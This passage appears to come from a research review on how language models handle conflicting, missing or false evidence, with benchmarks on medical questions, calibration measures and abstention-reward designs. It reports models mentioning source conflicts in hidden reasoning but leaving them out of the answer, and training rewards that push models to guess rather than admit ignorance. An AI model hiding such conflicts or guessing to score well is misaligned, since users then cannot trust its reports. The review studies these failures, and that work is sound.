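The models were much better at recognising missing evidence than conflicting evidence, and they tended to understate conflicts. For packet B, a model might tell someone that a difference in dose explains the conflicting results when the trials used the same dose. The person might then buy a stronger product for no reason.

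Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-6.1 Terra named 79.0% of all the states correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 78.4%, while Gemma-3-27B managed 50.1%. Always answering "compatible" would have scored 40%. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma, reached 57.4%, slightly less than the much smaller general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B. Zhang and colleagues switched off or minimised reasoning for most of the models, so some might do better in normal use.

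For the other two tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested each model with and without being told the correct evidence state and how to handle it. Even with this help, the models rarely matched the reference conclusion on unresolved conflicts:

| Model | Compatible | Apparent conflict | Insufficient evidence | Unresolved conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.7% | 82.1% | 96.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 89.3% | 77.2% | 99.0% | 4.1% |
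| Gemma-3-27B | 83.7% | 72.5% | 57.6% | 7.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.6% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.9% | 91.6% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95.1% | 93.0% | 100.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96.4% | 92.6% | 99.8% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 33.8% |

The high scores for insufficient evidence partly reflect the help, because a model already told that the abstracts are insufficient only has to repeat it. On the second task, the models handled 87.9% of these questions properly with the help and 78.3% without it. The questions about apparent conflicts were also easier than they sound, because Zhang and colleagues added the relevant condition to each one, such as the type of cell, so the model only had to find the matching study.

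On unresolved conflicts, the help raised the share of answers that committed to a conclusion and justified it from 6.3% to 17.1%, but agreement with the reference conclusion rose by less than one percentage point. The answers also became less reliable. The share that made only claims the abstracts supported fell from 75.2% to 71.4%, and the share that kept the same position throughout fell from 67.2% to 61.2%.

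A language model then assessed why answers had missed the reference conclusion. It attributed only 1.5% of the failures to misreading the evidence and 69.2% to describing the findings without favouring any of them. Zhang and colleagues call this an entrenched bias towards hedging, a label that assumes the models should have favoured one of the findings.

### Should an adviser commit or present both sides?

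Researchers disagree about how a model should answer a question like packet B. Zhang and colleagues require one main conclusion, with the opposing findings presented as limitations. Under their scoring instructions, an answer that declines to choose fails "even if scientifically defensible". Cattan and colleagues, who built the CONFLICTS benchmark, expect a neutral account of conflicting research. The answer "Three trials found relief and two did not" would therefore fail Zhang's test but pass Cattan's.

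Suppose packet B held four trials instead of five. One is blinded, has 2,000 participants and finds no difference between X and a placebo. The other three have 40 participants each and find 1.5 fewer cramps a week, but these participants know what they are taking. Their expectations could explain the relief. Weighted by size, the average over all four trials is only about 0.08 fewer cramps a week.

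The neutral summary "Three trials found relief and one did not" is accurate but would mislead most readers, who would take it as evidence for X. They would need to know about blinding and sample size to reach the right conclusion, and they asked an adviser partly because they don't. A better answer is: "Probably not. The one large, blinded trial found no difference. Three small trials reported relief, but the people in them knew they were taking X."

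Suppose there are only two trials, both blinded, with 400 similar patients each and the same dose. One finds two fewer cramps a week and the other finds no difference, both with narrow confidence intervals. Nothing in the reports favours either trial, so an assistant that picked one would have to invent a reason. Another assistant could just as easily pick the other, and two people with the same evidence would get opposite advice. Averaging the results gives one fewer cramp a week, which neither trial found.

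Two good trials of X disagree, and nobody has explained why. If X is cheap and safe for someone, an assistant can still suggest that they try it for a month and count their cramps, without claiming that X works.

Supporters of committing to one side can reply that people have to act on something, and that a model trained to present both sides will do so even when one is much stronger. Others can reply that a confident choice hides evidence the reader might have weighed differently, and that models are not yet good at choosing. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither justifies answering the same way every time. An adviser should commit when it can name a feature of the studies, such as size, blinding or a closer match to the patient, that would matter just as much if the results were reversed. Otherwise it should report the disagreement.

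Zhang and colleagues partly accept this. They say they kept only questions where one conclusion has clearly better support, such as those that set a randomised trial against preliminary findings. They also told the models that the number of studies is not enough to justify a choice. If every question were like the one with the large trial, their standard would be right.

Some of the questions may not be so clear. Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the reference conclusion on 264 of the 780 unresolved conflicts. On another 216, according to the automatic diagnosis, it chose a different conclusion that one of the abstracts supported. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 149 and 180. So when these models chose a supported conclusion, it was the reference only about half the time. Either the models are poor at weighing studies or the reference is often open to dispute.

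One question is about how a variant of the MTHFR gene relates to the risk of colorectal cancer. The reference conclusion is that the variant raises the risk. Gemini answered that it lowers the risk, based on a meta-analysis among the abstracts. Relying on a meta-analysis is sensible because it pools many studies, but the answer counted as a failure.

The way Zhang and colleagues chose the references may have contributed. They first used a formula to propose a conclusion for each question. It gave original studies a starting weight of 0.65 and reviews 0.62, and added up to 0.02 for the journal's ranking. Medical reviewers would usually give a good meta-analysis more weight than one of the studies in it. Reviewers then checked the proposed conclusions against the abstracts and agreed with each other about 88% of the time, but they were only deciding whether to accept each proposal. A better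 check would be to have experts choose conclusions without seeing the proposals, and measure how often they agree.

The low scores still show a real weakness. In the version with help, the prompt explicitly told the models to choose one conclusion, but most answers did not. The prompt's instruction not to use "quality rankings" may have confused them. When Zhang and colleagues clarified on 100 questions that comparing study designs was allowed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's matches rose only from 6 to 9, which could be due to chance.

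The result suggests that models often fail to weigh studies when asked to, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about 66% to 96% of medical disputes. A fairer benchmark would mark a model down both for hedging when one trial is much stronger and for taking sides when two trials are equally good.

### When the order of documents changes the answer

An adviser that commits should at least reach the same conclusion whichever document it reads first. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested this with HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes/no health questions. Each comes with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. They tested six openly available models with 4 to 14 billion parameters:

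| Pages shown | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% | 0.168 |

Every model was more accurate when the correct page came first, although for Qwen3.5-9B the difference was too small to rule out chance. Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. This is a serious problem for retrieval, which usually orders pages by how well they match the search rather than how reliable they are.

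The models' confidence often didn't reveal that their sources conflicted. For the question "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", one page recommended exercise to improve cholesterol levels, and the other said that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the first page came first and "no" when the order was reversed, both times with nearly 100% confidence. A person who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that the pages disagreed.

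An assistant could run each question with the pages in both orders and treat a changed answer as a sign of conflict. This would catch some unstable answers but miss most conflicts in this test, where every pair of pages disagreed but 74.8% to 88.6% of answers stayed the same.

The test allows only "yes" or "no", so a model can't report the disagreement even if it detects it. The test also uses ordinary web pages, often written informally, rather than medical studies. Larger models may be less sensitive to page order, but shuffling the pages also changed some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts in the test by Khatri and colleagues.

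### A score for deciding when to abstain

Han and colleagues also built a score for deciding which questions a model should answer. It combines the model's confidence, c, with an estimated risk, r, that the answer is wrong despite high confidence:

score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

α is set to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. A small classifier estimates r from the model's confidence and from numerical summaries of the question and pages. The system answers the questions with the highest scores and abstains on the rest.

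Suppose one answer has a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.70, and another has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10. Their scores are 0.125 and 0.35. A system that used confidence alone would give the first answer before the second, but this score reverses the order.

The table shows how much more accurate the chosen answers were, in percentage points, than when the system used confidence alone:

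| Share of questions the system aimed to answer | Incorrect page only | Incorrect page, then correct page |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| 50% | +20.4 | +10.4 |
| 25% | +33.4 | +14.4 |

These are large gains, but they depend on information that a real assistant wouldn't have. Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of pages, so the system would need to know in advance that it had only a misleading page, or that the misleading page came first. They also trained a classifier on a more general signal, how far confidence fell compared with seeing only the correct page, but it was worse at spotting wrong answers than confidence alone.

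The score also can't show why a system declined to answer, because it estimates the risk of a confident error without separating errors caused by a conflict from those caused by a single bad page. To give someone the reason, the system would still need labels for the individual documents.

### When information about the patient is missing

Evidence can also be missing about the patient rather than the treatment. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models tested chose this option in only 15.6% to 38.2% of cases. GPT-5 chose it in 19.2%, although it was less confident in its wrong answers than the other models.

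This is a weak test of missing information because the questions still included all the facts about the patient. If a question describes a clear case of appendicitis but "appendicitis" has been removed from the options, the information is sufficient and the list of options is faulty. Picking the nearest diagnosis is wrong, but answering "insufficient information" isn't strictly right either. Removing the examination findings from the question would be a better test.

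*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) examined prompts about whether the evidence is sufficient, using newer models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Some cases left out additional test results. The gain in safety depended on which judge rated the answers, and the loss of helpfulness varied by model.

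## When a model should answer from prior knowledge

When an assistant recognises that its documents are insufficient, it can decline to answer or use what the model learned in training. Joren and colleagues found that models can answer correctly even when the documents are insufficient, so always declining would lose some correct answers. The decision depends partly on whether the documents are silent, contradict what the model learned, or conflict with one another.

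### When the sources are silent

In packet D, the five pages don't mention cramps, but the model remembers relevant facts about X. The reason to use them is that the person still wants to know whether X works, even though the search failed. A pharmacist who found nothing in a reference book would pass on what they remembered from other reading.

The case for keeping to the documents is that nobody can look up a model's memory. It may be years out of date, and the model may produce a fluent answer when it has no real knowledge to draw on. Four considerations help to decide:

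| Consideration | Favours using memory | Favours keeping to the documents |
|---|---|---|
| The person's instruction | "Does X help with cramps?" | "What do these pages say about cramps?" |
| How fast the facts change | How muscles contract | Current safety warnings about X |
| The cost of an error | A month of a cheap, safe supplement | A serious bleed in someone on a blood thinner |
| Whether the reader can check | A named trial that they can look up | A general impression with no source |

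When its sources don't cover a point, an assistant can say so and then answer from background knowledge, labeled as such, instead of declining or answering as if the sources supported it. The reader gets the information and knows that it needs checking. The label must apply to the specific claims that come from background knowledge, and those claims must not cite the sources. A general warning at the end that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't show which sentences came from a source.

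Labelling a claim as prior knowledge doesn't make it more accurate. Labelling works best when the model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and models are often bad at this.

### DeclineCraft: when the model doesn't know either

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) included questions that models could not answer from either their documents or their training. It used a Minecraft wiki that keeps dated versions of its pages. The models could search 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. These pages answered 700 questions. Another 300 were about features that appeared only on pages created later. The researchers compared the March date with the models' published training cut-offs, and also asked these 300 questions without documents to see whether any model had already learned the answers.

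One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the searchable pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Three models responded in different ways:

| Model | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, with documents | The documents don't contain the answer and list only the other four materials | Admits the gap |
| Qwen3 32B, with documents and step-by-step reasoning | Copper horse armour isn't a recognised item, so it provides 0 points | Denies the premise |
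| Llama 3.3 70B, without documents | It provides 8 points | Invents an answer |

Only Gemma's response counts as a correct abstention. Qwen's is a form of over-closure because it treats a list that was complete in early 2025 as complete now. A model would make the same mistake if supplement X went on sale after its training ended and it told someone holding a bottle of X that X doesn't exist.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 40 combinations. The averages were:

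| Documents | Admitted not knowing (300 unanswerable questions) | Accuracy (700 answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Five passages from one search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| The same, with up to two more searches if the model asked | 46.4% | 69.3% |

When the models had only their memory to draw on, they rarely reported that it didn't contain the answer. The fact that a model answers is therefore poor evidence that its memory contains the answer. The models reported a missing answer more often when they were given documents that also lacked it, perhaps because a list of four materials makes it easier to notice that a fifth is missing.

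Further searching undid part of that benefit and barely improved accuracy. In one case, gpt-oss-120b correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment can't show whether the extra searches or the extra text caused the drop, but retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also made models less likely to abstain.

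Larger models were more accurate but no more likely to abstain when they lacked the answer, and newer models were no better at abstaining than older ones. Without documents, step-by-step reasoning made 8 of the 13 models significantly less likely to abstain, mostly because they denied the premise instead. This result changes if premise denials count as abstentions. The prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, and doing so might have prevented some of the denials.

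The 300 questions cover only cases where the model has no useful prior knowledge. They show the risk of letting a model answer from memory, but not how often such answers would be correct for someone with packet D.

### When the sources contradict what the model knows

Suppose a page lists X as safe with blood thinners, but the model recalls reports of bleeding. The page may be newer than the model's training data, and the model's recall may be wrong. The person may also want a summary of that page. But the page may be outdated, mistaken or written to sell X, and someone who trusts it could be badly hurt.

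A recent page deserves more trust on something that changes quickly, such as a dose recommendation, than on something that has been settled for decades. The assistant often can't tell whether the page or its prior knowledge is right, but it can still mention the disagreement, which gives the person a reason to check before taking X.

Mo and colleagues tested whether models question medical evidence that is plainly false. They reused MedEvidence questions and the accompanying trial reports, but replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. The nine models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

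Without the trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the false treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they responded to both similarly, and none refused to answer. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average. One model's reasoning reconciled the report with its mention of a "SIM card" by suggesting that this might be some kind of flat, absorbable material.

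Some of this behaviour is reasonable. A new drug's name looks much like an invented word, so a model with no knowledge of it should generally go by the trials. The models were also asked what the studies show, so it isn't wrong to report that. But they were wrong to treat mustard gas much as they treated a made-up drug, and to answer without a warning.

Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In the first, a separate model flagged the implausible evidence. In the second, the model answered from memory, then received that answer alongside the reports. Both remedies slightly increased uncertainty, but the models still tended to follow the false reports. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less likely to follow false reports.

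### Do models disclose the clash?

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. From a set of exam questions in health, psychology and economics, they kept 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote a convincing document in support of a wrong answer to each question. For example, it wrote in favor of draining the space around a stabbed man's lungs when he needed fluid drained from around his heart.

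In the first experiment, the models saw a multiple-choice question with a false document and gave an answer and a short justification. The test also included two older sets of questions. Only about a third of all responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The models usually gave the document's answer on every set except one, where the false claims were fairly obvious.

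All five models were more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned that it conflicted with the document. But Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned the conflict and still gave the document's answer. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek also mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Many chat services hide the reasoning, so their users wouldn't see a conflict mentioned only there.

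The second experiment put the documents into realistic requests, such as expanding someone's study notes or updating an emergency department's protocol. Several things affected how the models responded:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A more plausible false claim | The share of responses that flagged it fell from nearly all to about a quarter |
| A more formal document | Models made it less clear which statements came from the document; Claude Sonnet 5 also declined more often |
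| Higher stakes | Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 became less willing to do the task; flagging hardly changed |
| A different model | GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse |

The effect of plausibility is the most worrying for an adviser because models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims, which people could often have caught themselves, but few of the subtle ones. The models, not experts, scored plausibility, so the scores may not match what a person would find convincing.

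Luo and colleagues describe the failure to mention a clash as a lack of transparency. That is clearly right when the model notes the clash in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer. In other cases, the model may not have detected a clash. Picking the right option from a list is easier than recalling it while reading a detailed argument for something else, so a model that passed the initial test may still have failed to recall the right answer when it read the argument. The person asking gets no warning either way, but a developer would need different remedies depending on whether the model detected the clash.

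### When the sources conflict and memory could break the tie

With packet B, the model may have learned something in training that favours one side. Using it could help, because experts rely on background knowledge when they compare studies. In the test by Han and colleagues, models answering from memory alone were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, models given two pages that disagreed. But the health questions in that test had established answers, which had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Both conditions are unlikely to hold for an obscure supplement.

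A model's memory may also come from the same studies it is supposed to judge. Suppose again that each trial gives the right verdict 80% of the time and that the odds start even. Three favourable trials and two unfavourable ones then give a probability of 0.80 that X works. If the assistant counts the model's recollection that "X works" as another source of the same quality, the probability rises to 0.94. But if the model learned this from articles about the same five trials, the recollection adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.80. A model usually can't trace where it learned something, so it can't rule this out.

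A remembered reason is more useful than a remembered conclusion because the assistant can check it. If the assistant recalls that a journal retracted one of the favourable trials, it can look for the retraction notice and show it to the person. If it recalls only that X is generally considered effective, it has nothing specific to check. The assistant should use the reasons it remembers to decide what to look up, and should not count its general impression as a sixth trial. If it can't confirm a reason, it should still report the disagreement and label the reason as unverified.

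### What a documents-only instruction costs

Developers often tell a model to answer using only the documents provided. This makes sense for an assistant that explains a company's policies or summarises a contract, where outside knowledge could be wrong for that company. It also makes the answer easier to check. However, the model may then leave out correct information from its training.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tried to measure how much worse answers get when a model is told to use only the facts it is given. Six models answered 125 questions using facts from a knowledge graph. One prompt limited them to those facts, and another let them add their own knowledge. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the answers matched the reference answers.

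When the models received the correct set of facts, the result depended on how the scoring program read their answers:

| What the program could read | Effect of the documents-only prompt on the score |
|---|---|
| Only answers on a line beginning "Answer:" | 0.039 higher |
| Those answers, and also free text | 0.045 lower |

Both results were statistically significant, although they came from the same responses. The documents-only prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", but the other prompt specified no format, so the narrower scoring method penalised some of the freer answers for their format. Reading free text fixed this for 76 responses, all to the freer prompt, but that method may not have treated the two formats equally either. Testing more questions wouldn't solve the problem. Canedo concludes that a fair test would need the same answer format in both prompts and a scoring program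 known to read both sets of answers equally well.

The effect was much clearer when no facts were supplied. The models scored 0.035 when told to use only the supplied facts, and 0.299 when they could answer from memory. They mostly followed the instruction and held back answers they could have given. An early comparison by Canedo used the documents-only prompt when facts were present and a freer prompt when they were absent, so it seemed to show that supplying facts made answers to complex questions worse. Canedo has retracted that finding.

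Letting models use memory also gave some protection against wrong documents, but only when they already knew the answer. When the prompt allowed memory but supplied facts about an unrelated question, models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. For a little-known supplement, 0.006 is probably the better guide.

The documents-only instruction is therefore likely to make answers to packet D much less helpful, since the pages contain no useful information about cramps. This experiment gives no reliable estimate of how much the instruction hurts answers when the documents do contain the answer. A developer could avoid much of the harm by letting the model say what the documents don't cover and offer a separate answer labelled as prior knowledge.

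### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Labelling facts as remembered serves both values, because it tells people what the answer rests on and lets them decide whether to check it.

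OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an earlier update, from August 2026, that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Qwen failed to distinguish a false premise from an unsupported one when it denied that copper horse armour existed.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Chain of Command, the Model Spec's framework for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the developer's constraints. If a developer has limited an assistant to a company's documents, a user's request for general knowledge would not normally override that limit. The assistant can still say that the documents don't cover the question.

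These rules describe what OpenAI is aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

### A procedure for packet D

Some retrieval systems already make a few of these decisions separately. *BeliefRAG* (Pu, 2026) describes a program that first checks whether the passages it retrieved conflict or look unreliable. If they do, it removes the weak ones and searches for replacements. Otherwise, it estimates whether the model would answer correctly. If a correct answer seems unlikely, it searches again only if another search has a reasonable chance of helping.

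The program's estimate covers correct answers from any source, including memory, as Pu acknowledges. With packet D, it could therefore let a well-informed model answer without noting that the pages don't address the question. An assistant needs to check separately whether the documents contain the answer. For packet D, it could then proceed as follows:

1. Check the instructions. If the person or developer wants only what the pages contain, report that they don't mention cramps. If the rules allow it, offer to answer from general knowledge.
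2. Search again, using anything specific the model remembers, such as the name of a trial. Use a new page only if it really deals with X and cramps.
3. If the search fails, check what the model remembers. A particular trial in people with night cramps is worth reporting. A guess based on similar supplements is not knowledge about X, and the assistant should present it as a guess or leave it out.
4. Consider how quickly the facts change. If newer trials or warnings are likely, mention that the model's knowledge may be out of date.
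5. Consider the cost of an error. Where the cost is high, use memory to warn people but not to reassure them.
6. Give the answer in a form that the person can check, with the gap first and the remembered facts clearly labelled.

A model might answer, "None of the pages I found deals with cramps. From general knowledge, I recall a small trial in older adults that found little benefit from X. I couldn't find the trial to confirm this, and there may be newer ones. A clinical trial register would be a good place to check."

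The fifth step matters if the person also takes a blood thinner. If the model misremembers a report of bleeding and passes it on, the person may call a pharmacist unnecessarily. But if it misremembers X as safe, the person could have a serious bleed. The model should therefore suggest asking a pharmacist before taking X, even if it remembers only that X is safe. If it remembers a report of bleeding, it should also mention the report as unconfirmed.

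The procedure fails if the model invents the trial. The third step favours specific memories, but an invented one can be just as specific, like the 8 armour points in Llama's answer. A failed search for the trial is a warning sign, though a weak one if the trial is obscure. If the model dropped every memory that the search couldn't confirm, it would avoid this error but lose most of the benefit of using memory.

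Answering from prior knowledge also fails when a model can't detect that its knowledge is out of date. If the manufacturer changed the formula of X after the model's training ended, the model may describe the old product accurately and give no warning. The model could say when its training ended whenever it answers from memory, but the person would still have to know that the formula had changed.

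An assistant can also go wrong when one of the pages is the seller's list of benefits. The absence of cramps from that list counts against X, so an assistant that treated the page as irrelevant would give too much weight to what it remembers in X's favour.

The label can also get lost if another program extracts only the sentence about the trial and puts it in a health summary. The reader will then see an unsourced claim with no warning. Thakur and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents, which may not detect that a model had no basis for denying a premise. Assistants whose answers go to other programs should therefore record the source of each claim in a separate field, including "model memory" where that applies.

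## Training and checking the behaviour

To make an assistant follow such a procedure more reliably, a developer can train the model on it. This requires a way to score answers, and the choice of score affects what the model learns. Most scores in use measure how often answers are right or how well stated confidence matches accuracy, but neither shows why a model is unsure.

### Two measures of calibration

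Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about supplements. It is 90% confident in each of five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confident in each of the other five, of which two are right.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Here the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. Lower is better for both measures.

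A second assistant also gets six of the ten right, but says 60% every time:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers, 60% for five | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.240 | 0 |

The second assistant has a perfect ECE, although its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. The first assistant has a better Brier score because that score also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

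### Contradictory evidence can leave confidence high

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested how different kinds of evidence affect a model's stated confidence. In one condition, they took a passage that supported the right answer and added negated versions of half its sentences. These are GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on science questions:

| Evidence shown | Average confidence | Accuracy |
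|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% |
| Supporting passage | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| Supporting passage plus negated sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| Negated sentences only | 82.7% | 57.2% |
| Unrelated passage | 71.4% | 53.0% |

The contradictions did not lower the model's confidence. GPT-4o, the other model tested, was 97.7% confident with the contradictions and 98.6% without them.

Accuracy also stayed high, so calibration was no worse than with the supporting passage alone. The model may have used knowledge from its training to tell the true sentences from the negated ones. That is a good way to answer a science question, but the high confidence doesn't show the user that the sources contradict each other. Both models are from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

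### SuffiCE: confidence that follows the evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, train a model to estimate, before it answers, how likely it is to be right with the evidence it has. They call each combination of a question and some evidence an "evidence state", but this describes only what the model can see, not whether the sources settle the question, are silent or conflict. Their method, SuffiCE, has four steps:

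1. Take one question and build several subsets of its evidence. For a medical case, each subset contains the patient's history and a different selection of the physical examination, scans and other tests.
2. Have the model answer ten times from each subset. The share of right answers is the success rate for that subset.
3. Ask the model whether it has enough information to answer or should seek more. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "answer" when those are the only two options.
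4. Train the model until this confidence matches the success rate.

One case is a newborn with a blocked bowel caused by Hirschsprung disease. The X-ray shows a blockage but not its cause, and the biopsy confirms the diagnosis. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Evidence | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
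| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The trained model was still too confident without the biopsy, but it was no longer nearly certain.

Li and colleagues show that the average squared error of such a confidence has two parts. Let m be the number of subsets for a question. For any two of them, let d be the change in confidence from one to the other minus the change in success rate. Then:

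average squared error = average of (mean confidence − mean success rate)² + average of (sum of d² over all ordered pairs) / (2m²)

Both averages are over questions and give more weight to those with more subsets. The first term measures whether the model is too confident or too cautious about a question overall, and the second measures whether its confidence changes with the evidence.

Suppose a question has two subsets, with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9. A model that assigns 0.5 to both is perfectly calibrated, since it is right half the time overall. The first term is 0, but d is 0.8 in one direction and −0.8 in the other, so the second term is (0.64 + 0.64)/8, or 0.16. A model that assigns 0.2 and 1.0 is slightly overconfident, so its first term is 0.01, but its second term is 0 because its estimates differ by exactly as much as the success rates do.

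Li and colleagues tested SuffiCE on real hospital admissions, medical exam cases and Wikipedia questions that require three facts. It lowered the Brier scores of three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6 by 20% to 60% from their levels before training. Platt scaling, a simple formula that rescales the untrained model's confidence, achieved much of the same gain. For Qwen3.5-9B on the exam cases, the score fell from 0.268 to 0.134 with Platt scaling and to 0.107 with SuffiCE. Across all the tests, SuffiCE's scores were 5% to 28% lower than those from Platt scaling.

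Unlike rescaling, however, SuffiCE can change which cases the model is more confident about. In some of the Wikipedia questions, each fact is needed to look up the next. With only the first two of the three necessary paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B was right 6% of the time. Its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 afterwards. Models trained only on complete evidence did worse on every measure, which suggests that the varied subsets caused the improvement.

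The training targets are rough because ten answers give only an approximate success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will fall between 30% and 70% about nine times in ten. The test sets were also small, with 60 to 80 cases or questions each.

SuffiCE's confidence score is meant to match the chance of being right, so a low score doesn't show whether evidence is missing or the sources conflict. The right score could be 0.5 for both packet A and packet B. A model that learned about X in training might be right 90% of the time with packet D, so a high score would be correct even though the pages never mention cramps. Li and colleagues varied the evidence by leaving parts out, not by adding contradictions, so their results don't show how the method handles conflicting sources.

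### Penalties that make abstaining worthwhile

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A common reward is 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer then scores the same as "I don't know", so guessing earns a higher score on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

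In *EchoSpec* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B initially abstained on 47% of test questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 steps of training with such a reward, this fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the training run.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks encourage guessing in the same way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Adding search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still score points when the search finds nothing useful. In a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they also attribute hallucinations to how models first learn to predict text.

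Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − k(1 − p)

This is above 0 only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model abstain below a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives:

k = t/(1 − t)

| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
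|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. A low threshold might suit a question about a cheap, safe supplement, while a question about bleeding might need a much higher one. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions, because a model can't match its caution to a hidden penalty.

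### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence with each answer and subtract the squared error from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores -0.81. At 50%, the scores are 0.75 and -0.25.

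If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximises its average reward by stating confidence p, and the average reward is then p². It therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence accurately. Some calibration penalties lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with even odds would gain an average of 0.5 for correctness but lose 0.69 for uncertainty. The model would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which incurs no penalty.

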